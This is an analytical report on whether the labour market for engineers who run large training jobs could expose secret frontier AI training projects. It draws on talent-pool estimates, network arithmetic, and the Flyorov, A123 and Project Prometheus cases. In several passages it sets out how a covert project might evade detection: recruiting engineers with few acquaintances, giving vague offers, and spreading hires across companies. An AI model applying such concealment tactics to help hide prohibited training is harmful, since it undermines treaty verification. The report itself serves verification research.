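# Can the market for AI engineers expose secret frontier training projects?

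## Why the people needed for a large training run might give a secret one away

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Training one has so far taken thousands of specialised chips and people who had run very large computing jobs before. Few people have this experience, and anyone who wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to find, recruit and pay some of them, and keep them quiet. An outsider might see signs of any of this, but it is an open question whether the signs would be enough to expose the project.

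A legal limit on frontier training, whether in national law or in a treaty like those some researchers have proposed, would bind only those who could be caught breaking it. A covert training effort is a project to train a frontier-level model while hiding its existence from regulators, rival states or treaty inspectors. Its talent signature is the set of observable traces it leaves by finding, hiring, paying and keeping skilled people. No covert frontier project is publicly known to have been caught this way, so all the evidence is indirect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists both the size of the risk from secret projects and the means of detecting them among its open research questions.

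Most thinking about how to detect secret training projects starts with the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). Below that size, the cooling equipment that gives a data centre away is small enough that a hotel or supermarket might have something similar. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and it assumes that nobody is hiding anything. If the owner tries to conceal the site, they cannot rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

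The people working on a training run could therefore be a second source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only two include monitoring researchers' employment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, is first author of both: Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people, so this evidence becomes weaker at the same small sites where satellites begin to fail.

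### What a large training run involves

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are random at the start. Software feeds the model a batch of text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures how wrong the predictions were, corrects every parameter slightly, and fetches the next batch. A training run repeats this loop over trillions of tokens. Engineers call the long first phase pre-training. In post-training, they then use chosen examples and practice tasks to train the model to follow instructions.

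No single chip could hold a frontier model or process the training text in a useful time, so engineers spread both the model and the text over thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step. Usually, every chip waits for the slowest, and if one fails, they all stop and the job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta. (A GPU is the type of chip on which most AI training runs.) A job with about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, the same method would face a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover from each, leaving 44 per cent of the time for useful training. The engineers raised that figure to 80 per cent only by redesigning the software so that most of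 the cluster keeps training while the broken part restarts. Nobody could have learned this remedy on a small cluster, where the original method worked well.

### The jobs, and which of them people learn only by doing

Cluster and network engineers connect the machines, keep data flowing to them and find any that are slow or broken. Problems tend to appear as the cluster grows. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that speed up as the first few machines are added and then stop speeding up, often because of the network beneath the training software. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup describes a similar problem on a cluster of only 504 GPUs. A storage bottleneck that was absent in tests on two to four machines appeared at around 60, and five organisations had to share their monitoring data to diagnose it.

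The engineers who write distributed-training software decide how to divide the model among the chips and how the chips exchange results. Going from 16 to 60 machines on the same cluster cut processing speed by more than a fifth until the engineers retuned how the software divided the work. Numerical debugging is a different trade, in which engineers watch the loss, a running measure of the model's error, and try to explain why it has jumped, stalled or stopped being a valid number.

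A large training run also needs people to collect, clean and mix the training text, pre-training researchers to choose the model's design and decide which new ideas to trust, and post-training staff.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing a job and that nobody has fully written down. The six jobs depend on it unequally. Data preparation and modest post-training depend on it least, since a newcomer can practise both on a few chips. Shawn Wang, co-host of an AI engineering podcast, was already describing the methods for adapting an open model as readily available in an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*. (Where post-training itself runs on thousands of chips, the cluster problems come back.)

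Pre-training research is somewhere in the middle. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. But it also reports that practitioners complain that many ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones. Anyone with a modest budget can come up with ideas, but knowing which ones will work at large scale takes either large experiments or someone who remembers the results of earlier ones.

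Cluster engineering, distributed software and numerical debugging depend most on tacit knowledge, and one of Meta's failures shows why. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) defines silent data corruption as a defective chip returning a wrong answer without raising an alarm. During the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced one such case to 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They used the parameters' position in the model to work out which server held them, then ran diagnostic tools. Numerical faults of this general kind interrupted the job 37 times. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days.

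Such a fault is hard to diagnose because it can look like harmless noise or like other problems. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports that the corruption may pass for harmless noise or may cause loss spikes and stalled progress. Bad data, a software bug or too large a correction at each step can also make the loss spike. An engineer who has seen all of these has some idea where to look first.

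Practice with silent corruption is also hard to get. If each server in that job held eight GPUs, the usual number, the seven bad servers were about one in 570, so an engineer who had only worked with fifty servers would probably never have seen one. Silent corruption is routine at the frontier. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from it in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

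Some of this knowledge is being published and built into software. Altenbernd and Wiesner have published a detection method, though they tested it only on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Meta has built a tool that searches for the server behind a stalled job. When its engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Numerical faults still often needed a person. Less of the work therefore depends on tacit knowledge than before, and what remains may mostly concern rare and ambiguous failures.

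Wang thought that a thief who stole a finished model's parameters would still lack the "hard-won expertise" of managing large GPU clusters, some of which is specific to one installation. He and his co-host, Alessio Fanelli, were well-informed commentators rather than engineers at a frontier laboratory, but Meta's account supports their view.

### From a vacancy to a detection

Suppose, then, that a covert project lacks someone who can do one of these jobs. For the vacancy to expose the project, a whole series of things has to happen:

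1. The project needs a person with a particular experience.
2. Its recruiter approaches somebody who has it.
3. That person accepts, and changes employer, moves away, or stops publishing and answering friends.
4. The project pays, directly or through a front company, a business that hides who is really hiring, buying or paying.
5. A colleague, a relative, a rival recruiter or a bank notices something odd.
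6. One of them tells an authority or a journalist.
7. An analyst sets this report beside others and infers that one project lies behind them.

The chain fails if any link breaks, and most of the links can have innocent explanations. People change jobs, move abroad and stop posting on social media for many ordinary reasons. The seventh step is hard because an analyst must pick out the rare sinister case from among these. But every hire starts a new chain, and so does every refusal, because a person who turns down a strange offer has learned something about the project and has no obligation to it.

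The published proposals focus on the last three links. Scher and Thiergart mention spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. Scher adds financial intelligence, which might detect hiring as well as chip rentals. Scher also judges that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, though nobody has tried any of these methods on a hidden AI project.

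Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the people involved might expose a secret training run, because large groups find it hard to collude without somebody talking. By their count, developers publicly name 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The lists follow no common definition. They leave out many people who would know something, such as the builders of the data centre, and presumably include many whom a bare-bones secret project wouldn't need. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably insiders would expose such a project, because a violator could confine the work to a small, well-vetted and closely watched team.

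Their argument is mainly about insiders, who know the secret and might give it away. The talent signature also includes what outsiders can see without knowing any secret. Some of this evidence appears before training begins, because a project has to recruit at least some of its engineers first. Even a weak early warning of this kind would be useful.

### Who might try, and whom they could hire

Scher considers three adversaries: a state with a secret programme, an established AI organisation that breaks the rules, and rogue academics or researchers with few resources. For studying hiring, it is more useful to group developers by what they can offer people and what they can threaten them with, which differ greatly between a state, a company or rich individual, and a criminal group. The claims below about these groups are inferences, since there are no known cases to check them against.

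A state may not need the labour market. It can reassign engineers from universities, the armed forces or national companies, give a dull official reason for their absence, restrict their travel and imprison those who talk. But if its own citizens lack the necessary experience, it must recruit abroad, where foreign intelligence services may be watching for such recruitment.

An AI company that already trains large models could staff a hidden project with its own employees, without hiring anyone. The first four links of the chain would then barely apply, and detection would depend on employees, who can resign, talk to friends or go to a regulator. A rich individual who starts from nothing is much more exposed. He can match any salary, but he has to approach strangers, and a group of well-known engineers leaving good jobs for an unknown employer will cause gossip.

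A criminal group would find recruiting hardest. It cannot offer a respectable career or shares in a company that will one day go public, and the people it wants already have excellent legal jobs. It would have to deceive them, coerce them or pay them enough to make up for the risk of prison. A ban would extend this problem to other private developers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level if states made such work a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is even roughly right, a recruiter would have to approach more people for each one who accepted, so more people outside the project would know about it.

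### Two opposed expectations

Hiring for a secret training run would probably be noticed, because few people have personally helped run training jobs on thousands of AI chips or more. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group is probably in the hundreds. Many of these people have studied or worked together. Wang described a "really small community" in which news travelled at San Francisco parties and through job changes, even when the laboratories published nothing. News of a strange job offer or a well-known engineer's disappearance would probably spread in such a community. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice any secret effort with many researchers and chips.

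The hiring might equally go unnoticed. In the same interview, Wang also remarked that people leave the laboratories all the time, so one more departure would be weak evidence of a secret project. The number of people to hide may also be falling. Scher and colleagues allow that a smaller effort, such as work on an alternative approach to machine intelligence, might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Scher expects that once AI systems become good enough at AI research, most of that research will need computing power but no human experts. Baker and colleagues think that even then, somebody would have to lead the project and to build and maintain the data centre. But there are far more electricians and technicians than people who have trained frontier models, and hiring them would attract much less notice.

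The two expectations are compatible if they describe projects of different sizes, and Scher and colleagues hold both. The remaining disagreement is over which one applies to a frontier-level project. That depends on how many experienced outsiders the project would still have to recruit, and how unusual their recruitment would look in a field where people change jobs so often.

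## How many people can run very large training jobs, and how well they know one another

How much a covert project's recruiting would stand out depends partly on the size of the experienced pool, meaning everyone who has personally helped run training jobs on thousands of AI chips or more. Nobody seems to have published a count of these people. Estimates of groups that overlap with the pool range from fewer than 150 people to hundreds of thousands.

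### Where the estimates come from

Two industry leaders have agreed that fewer than 1,000 people can build a frontier model, but the same journalist, Alex Heath, suggested that number to both. In December 2024 Heath asked Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, whether he would put the number of such researchers under 1,000. "Yeah," Rao replied, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024). Eight months later, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked a similar question of David Luan, who then led Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence and had earlier run research teams at OpenAI. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute", and that perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of the 150. Heath said the total was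 still less than 1,000, and Luan said it probably was.

The two "under 1,000" answers are not independent measurements. Both men knew the market well because they recruited in it, but each was also explaining why his industry pays so much for so few people.

Luan's answer has spread further than Rao's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft discussed in the previous section, cites his figure of 150 as its evidence for "hundreds" of critical people. The draft's other figure, 5,000 technical staff, has a firmer basis. It starts from the 2,708 contributors credited on six models and adds an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail to count. The draft also estimates the size of much wider groups, up to the tens of millions of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.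 Scher drew on these estimates when he wrote in 2026 that the researchers relevant to frontier development number "thousands or tens of thousands".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a far larger number in a CNBC interview in August 2025 (Ma, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, 2025; Squawk Pod, *The Sam Altman Interview 8/8/25*, 2025). Asked how many people know something that others don't, he replied that there were probably "many thousands" of people whom OpenAI could find, and tens or hundreds of thousands in the world, who were capable of discovering the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. He was counting people by their ability to make new discoveries, whether or not they had ever worked on a large cluster. He also had a reason to say that the famous names were replaceable, because OpenAI was losing staff to Meta at the time.

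| Who is counted | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a very large computing budget | under 150 | his judgement, in Heath |
| The same, plus other very valuable contributors | about 650 | his judgement, in Heath |
| Researchers able to build a new frontier model | under 1,000 | Heath's figure, accepted by Rao and Luan |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | about 5,000 | contributor lists, rounded up by Scher and colleagues |
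| Researchers relevant to frontier development | thousands or tens of thousands | Scher, from the treaty draft |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | about 70,000 | estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| People capable of finding the missing ideas | tens or hundreds of thousands | Altman's guess, in Ma |

The largest estimate is at least several hundred times the smallest, but they hardly contradict one another because they count different groups. Luan could be right that fewer than 150 people should lead a frontier project while Altman is right that 100,000 could learn to contribute to one. A project would look for an experienced leader in Luan's group, but it could recruit from Altman's if it had years to train its own staff.

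None of the rows measures how many people have experience running very large training jobs, and the lowest estimates may leave out many of them. Rao told Heath that scaling up a model takes "infrastructure talent", which he distinguished from AI talent itself. He thought a growing number of people could build and manage the infrastructure, whereas top researchers were as hard to find as star basketball players. An estimate that counts only elite researchers leaves out many of these infrastructure engineers, whom a covert project would also need.

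### Counting the names on model reports

Developers often publish lists of the people who worked on a model, and these are the closest thing to a census. The treaty draft counts 470 contributors to GPT-5, 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, 559 to Llama 3, 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Qwen3 and 168 to Kimi K2. Even these simple counts are not fully reliable, since Baker and colleagues found 529 names for Llama 3 rather than 559.

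A larger problem is that a credited person may have had nothing to do with running the cluster. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) credits the contributors to one of Google's model families in a single alphabetical list without roles. The list includes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates 39 core contributors to a South Korean model from 13 others. Eleven of the 13 work at universities, including New York University and Stanford, and presumably did not help run the training jobs.

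Lists that give roles can also lead readers to overcount, because the same person may appear under several roles. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 people for pre-training data, 17 for data used midway through training and 30 for post-training data, but those 58 entries cover only 35 people. The same person leads all three groups.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the people who ran the machines from everyone else. It lists three of its 27 authors under infrastructure and another seven under model training, though one of those seven also appears under six other headings. Job titles still need care, because *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) also lists three people for infrastructure, but for inference, which means running the finished model rather than training it.

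If the leading companies divided their work as Cao and colleagues did, 11 to 37 per cent of their 5,000 technical staff, or roughly 550 to 1,850 people, would have run training jobs. This estimate is very rough because it applies the division of work in one small team, which was testing a new model design, to companies a hundred times its size. It also leaves out engineers who have retired or moved to other industries, and those at cloud providers and chip makers who helped keep other companies' clusters running. A pool of several hundred to a few thousand people seems plausible. A more precise estimate would need the companies' own staff records.

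Another way to count is to read people's CVs, as Schons, Bermejo and colleagues did in *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) for 403 consultancies with about 3.27 million employees. Two reviewers rated 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand, and the researchers tested keyword filters and language models against those ratings. They estimated that the consultancies employed 1,121 people with real skill in machine learning research, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. Eight firms, not all from the sample, also attempted a three-day research task, and five did well enough to earn at least a conditional recommendation. These results suggest that capable people work well outside the famous laboratories. But neither the CV search nor the task tested whether anyone could run thousands of chips, and Schons and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may exclude specialists in machine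 learning operations, who are closer to the engineers a covert project would need.

The method also failed on an AI company, finding only nine research staff among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. The researchers call this implausibly low. They say they had calibrated the method on consultancies, where research staff are rare, and had no individual assessments of Anthropic's CVs to correct it.

An authority that wanted names rather than a total would face a worse problem, because most of the people it picked out would be unqualified. The researchers' final method recognised 79 per cent of the qualified people in their test set and correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of the rest. If a filter of that quality were applied to all 3.27 million employees, of whom 1,121 were qualified, it would pick out about 890 qualified people and about 240,000 unqualified ones.

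### A small world of former colleagues

For a covert project, the size of the pool may matter less than how well its members know one another. Luan's career shows how these connections form, because each time he changed jobs he left behind people who know him and met new ones. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, led a language-model project at Google, co-founded a start-up called Adept, and in 2024 took most of its technical team to Amazon. He has since left Amazon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

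Many of the best-known researchers have moved among the same few companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as one tightly connected ecosystem whose companies hire from the same small pool. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Google rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024, but he later left again for OpenAI. Researchers who return to former employers or work for one rival after another have to keep a secret project from several groups of former colleagues.

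Some of these moves have been measured, but not enough to map the network. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, has analysed where engineers go, and *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the flow as one-sided. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Microsoft's AI chief hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and that xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Axios counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, many of whom have probably never trained a model. These figures show that many people at different large firms used to work together, but not how many of them still talk to each other.

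The pool is also geographically concentrated. According to the introduction to a podcast from The Verge, reproduced in Briefly's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, the vast majority of top researchers work at a few companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. An engineer there can change employers without moving their children to new schools or leaving friends behind.

Published contributor lists give an outsider a rough first idea of who has worked with whom. Two of the 1,135 people listed for Gemini 1.5 may never have met, but two members of a ten-person training team almost certainly know each other well. Luan explained to Heath that in ordinary software, one engineer can build the save button while another builds cloud storage. In training a model, every choice about pre-training, post-training or speed affects all the others, because they all end up in the same set of parameters.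 The people making those choices therefore have to talk constantly. This would also make it hard for a covert project to hide from its engineers what they were building by giving each of them a small piece of the work.

Referrals depend on the same ties. A CV shows where an engineer worked, but her former colleagues also know whether she was the one who found the fault when something broke. Rao, for example, could tell Heath that a man from his old company, now at OpenAI, was arguably the best GPU programmer in the world. Covert recruiters would want this kind of advice and would have to ask for it, and everyone they asked would then know that somebody was recruiting. Recruits who come through referrals will also often know one another already.

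### An invented pool of 2,000

Some arithmetic shows how much the connections matter. Every number in this example is invented, although a pool of 2,000 is near the top of the rough range above. Suppose each member knows 100 of the others, and a covert project recruits ten members at random. (Ten is a small team, but Luan thinks frontier training suits small teams of very good people.)

Take one person who was not recruited. The chance that she knows any particular recruit is 100 in 2,000, or 5 per cent, so the chance that she doesn't is 95 per cent. The chance that she knows none of the ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.60. The chance that she knows at least one is therefore

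1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

About 40 per cent of the pool, or 800 people, would know somebody who had joined the secret project.

The percentage of the pool who know a recruit depends heavily on the pool's size, which is very uncertain. It would be 89 per cent in a pool of 500 and just under 10 per cent in a pool of 10,000. The number of people who know a recruit changes much less, from about 440 in a pool of 500 to 800 in a pool of 2,000 and 950 in a pool of 10,000. It cannot exceed 1,000, because the ten recruits have 100 acquaintances each. Whether the pool contains 2,000 people or 10,000 therefore hardly matters to a covert project. The number of people each recruit knows matters much more, so a careful project would look for engineers who know few others in the pool.

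Even people who know a recruit may well not notice anything. Most of the 800 would know only one of the ten, so they would see at most one acquaintance take a new job. Only about 170 would know two or more recruits, and the roughly 20 who know three or more would be best placed to see a pattern.

Hiring a whole team leaves fewer possible witnesses, but each of them sees more people leave. Suppose the ten recruits already work together and, in the extreme case, all have the same friends. Each knows the nine others and the same 91 outsiders. Only those 91 people, less than 5 per cent of the pool, know anyone in the project, so the number of possible witnesses falls from 800 to 91. Each of the 91, however, knows all ten recruits and would see them leave at once.

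Real teams lie somewhere in between. If each of the ten members shared 60 outside acquaintances with the rest of the team and had 31 others chosen at random, about 350 people would know at least one recruit, and at least 60 would know all ten. Hiring a team is therefore less noticeable across the field as a whole but much more noticeable to the team's friends. It is most noticeable to the old employer, which has lost everyone who did a particular job.

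Whether those friends would become suspicious depends on the explanation they heard. Amazon's hiring of Adept's team was public, and Heath notes that similar deals have since become common. In these deals, a large company hires a start-up's founders and technical staff and pays a licensing fee, while the start-up continues without them. Ten engineers who left together would attract gossip either way, but there would be much more suspicion if they kept their destination secret than if they joined a named company under such a deal.

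### Chinese and Western engineers

The example treats the pool as one community, but people in China may form a separate one. None of the estimates above divides the pool by country. Three of the six models whose contributors Scher and colleagues counted are Chinese (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2), and they account for 544 of the 2,708 names, or one in five. China's true share of experienced people may be higher, because the Chinese lists are much shorter and may include fewer minor contributors.

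It is harder to establish how many of those 544 have worked or studied with engineers at the Western laboratories. Comparing lists of names would be a poor test, because many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. Career histories would be better, but Schons and colleagues warn that English-language LinkedIn searches probably miss many people outside the West. The Solar list shows that academic ties can cross borders, at least between South Korea and the United States.

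News may travel less well between China and the West. Luan told Heath that DeepSeek surprised the world by going straight to reasoning models, without taking every intermediate step that its rivals had taken. The surprise came even though DeepSeek was not hiding. But a company's success can surprise people who know its staff quite well, so this is weak evidence about how many friendships there are between people in the two places.

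If the pools are mostly separate, a secret project would be much harder to detect through engineers in other countries. Suppose the invented pool of 2,000 is split evenly between two countries, and each person knows 95 people in her own country and five in the other. If a project recruits ten people at random from one country, about 625 of their compatriots would know at least one of them, compared with only about 50 people in the other country. A government trying to learn of a foreign project from its own engineers would have to rely on those 50, while most of the potential witnesses would live under the government that might be running it.

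## What recruiting and departures reveal

The possible witnesses in the last example all knew someone who had joined the secret project. People who turn down an offer are also witnesses, and there may be several of them for every recruit.

### The people who say no

Suppose a covert project needs ten experienced engineers, and one in five of the people it approaches accepts. It has to approach 50 people, and 40 of them refuse. Suppose too that each person who refuses has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the approach to an authority or a journalist. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that all 40 stay quiet is about 0.45, so the chance of at least one report is

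1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The answer depends heavily on both invented rates. For the same ten hires, the chance of at least one report would be:

| Share who accept | Refusals | If 0.5% of refusers report | If 2% report | If 5% report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in two | 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| one in five | 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| one in ten | 90 | 36% | 84% | 99% |

Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. A ban on frontier training would probably lower the acceptance rate and make people more willing to report the project, and both changes would hurt it. Recruiting through trusted friends would help the project by raising the acceptance rate and making people less willing to report it.

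The calculation also assumes that the 40 people decide independently, although they would all hear much the same cover story. Suppose that half the time everybody believes the story and nobody reports anything, and otherwise each refuser has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. Each refuser's average chance of reporting is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 55 to 40 per cent.

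A careful recruiter would also say very little at first. If 30 of the 40 lose interest before they hear anything odd, only ten have anything to report, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. But vague offers probably attract fewer people. Axios reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money, so a recruiter who refuses to discuss the first three can offer them only pay.

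Candidates learn more about a secret project from an interview than from a recruiter's first approach. To find out whether a candidate has run a job on thousands of chips, an interviewer has to ask her about particular faults and how she fixed them, and a good engineer can guess from the questions what the project is building. Companies already worry about what people disclose when they apply for jobs. According to Axios, Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. The candidates allegedly leaked information to the recruiter, but a candidate who hears a secret codename also learns something about the recruiter.

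### Where a departure shows

When an engineer accepts an offer, her manager and colleagues are the first to know she is leaving. Most will ask where she is going. If she won't say, they may wonder why, but people also keep quiet about a new start-up, a job with a direct competitor or an illness.

Outsiders have to rely on public traces, which are slow to show that an engineer has left. Her professional profile is out of date until she edits it. A paper she finished before leaving may come out months later under her old employer's name, and a conference may still list her as a speaker. Her absence becomes visible only when new papers and talks stop appearing, and a cluster engineer who never published or spoke in public would leave no such gap.

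The best evidence on departures comes from a wartime weapons programme and two lawful companies.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but tried to keep up with research on fission, the splitting of atoms. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* adds that this was one of a series of letters to scientists and officials.

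Flyorov was right about the silence. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when the war began in September 1939. American papers continued to appear until June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to let a committee see fission papers before publication. The censorship was complete within a few weeks. Flyorov wrote to Stalin about 22 months later.

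American physicists were also changing jobs. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, says that war work soon absorbed most of the country's physicists, so that hardly any papers reached the committee. An analyst who noticed the missing papers would have detected this movement of physicists, but most of them were working on other projects. By November 1941 the American government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research, compared with several million dollars for a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it did not decide to enlarge the uranium work until December. Anyone who inferred a large American bomb programme from the missing papers in 1940 or early 1941 would therefore have been wrong, although the programme was growing by the time Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

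Flerov also couldn't tell from the missing papers how far each country had got. German physicists had been as silent as American ones, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* recounts that Soviet scientists who went to Germany at the end of the war found that the German project had not advanced very far.

Flyorov's letter probably didn't matter much. Linda Hall Library says that Stalin promptly started a bomb programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* says that Soviet intelligence had discovered the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion, well before April 1942. Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, recalled in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) that important information about the start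 of the American work arrived in 1942 and 1943. Flyorov's reasoning was good, but others had probably already told his government the same thing.

He also had advantages that an analyst looking for a secret AI project might lack. He was an expert on fission and knew what others in the field ought to be publishing. The bookseller Ptak quotes a claim that the lack of American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, though Ptak notes that the pact between Hitler and Stalin was another reason not to reply. The censorship was also public. *Time* magazine reported that American scientific bodies had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

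Flyorov's method worked mainly because a whole field had stopped publishing. A covert training project might remove only ten people from a field where thousands of others keep publishing, and many of the engineers it wanted would probably have published little anyway. The method would work better on a state programme that took professors from universities, because professors are expected to publish.

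### Apple's battery engineers

Apple's attempt to build a car became public in February 2015, partly because A123 Systems, which made batteries for electric vehicles, noticed that its engineers were leaving. Its chief technology officer, Mujeeb Ijaz, left for Apple in June 2014. Holley, in *Electric-Car Battery Maker A123 Sues Apple for Poaching Employees*, reports that four more employees had started at Apple within about a month of A123's lawsuit. According to AppleInsider's *Apple poached battery manufacturer employees for own project, lawsuit alleges*, the people Apple hired were key members of a division Ijaz had run.

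The departures must have been obvious to A123. MacRumors' *Apple Facing Lawsuit for Poaching Key Battery Engineering Employees From A123 Systems* (2015) reports that two of the five were scientists on separate projects, and that A123 shut both projects down because it had trouble finding replacements. A123 also found, on its own computers, emails between its former employees and Apple's recruiters. It wrote to Apple for assurances, but Apple reportedly stopped answering. A123 sued on 6 February 2015, eight months after Ijaz had left, and the press found the lawsuit less than two weeks later.

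A123 said in its complaint that it believed Apple was also trying to hire battery engineers from LG Chem, Samsung SDI, Panasonic, Toshiba and Johnson Controls, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple sued for poaching engineers, hinting at car in the works*. It also said that Ijaz had contacted one of its partners, SiNode Systems, on Apple's behalf. A123 was well placed to hear about such approaches because it worked in the same specialised field.

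An outsider would have learned much less from public profiles. When MacRumors looked up the five on LinkedIn, many still gave A123 as their employer and none mentioned Apple. One said he had worked for a "Bay area startup" since January. Reporters found more by searching for people who did list Apple, although this method misses anyone who is hiding their new employer. The Christian Science Monitor describes a search that turned up more than 60 former Tesla employees at Apple, and at least six other engineers from A123. But the 60 included lawyers and retail staff, and some of the A123 engineers had titles as vague as "Technical Program Manager".

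None of this evidence proved that Apple was working on a car. The lawsuit alleged only that Apple was building a large battery division, and MacRumors noted that the engineers might be improving batteries for Apple's other devices. The reports of a car also depended on a source in the motor industry, who had told Reuters the week before that Apple wanted to learn how to make one. The hires could have had several other explanations without this tip, which made them look like part of a car project.

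A123's account also comes from a company seeking damages. Apple told the court in early March that it was exploring a resolution, according to Fortune (2015). *Apple Asks Federal Court to Dismiss Employee Poaching Lawsuit* (Weiss, 2015) reports that a week later Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that A123 had not provided enough evidence.

A covert AI project could avoid some of Apple's mistakes. It could hire one engineer from each of five companies, so that no employer lost a whole team, and it could choose large companies, where one departure would matter less than it did at A123. It would also face fewer such lawsuits in California, where many of the engineers live, because A123 relied on noncompete agreements, which California courts generally refuse to enforce.

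### A hundred quiet hires at Project Prometheus

Project Prometheus, an AI company co-led by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and scientist Vik Bajaj, assembled a much larger team before the press described it. The New York Times revealed the company in November 2025, relying on three people familiar with it, according to *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The company had $6.2 billion in funding and was developing AI for engineering and manufacturing. The Independent reported in *‘Copycat’ Jeff Bezos becomes latest billionaire to launch AI startup* that it had already hired 100 employees, some of them from Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

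The Decoder says it is unclear when Prometheus was founded, so outsiders can't say exactly how long it went unnoticed, but it was at least five months. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) reports that Prometheus is believed to have bought General Agents, a small AI company, in June. A handful of its staff joined Prometheus, including its two founders, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The press reported the deal only in late November, about a week after Prometheus became public knowledge. By then reporters knew to ask about Prometheus, whereas in June a few people's move to an unknown company would hardly have been news.

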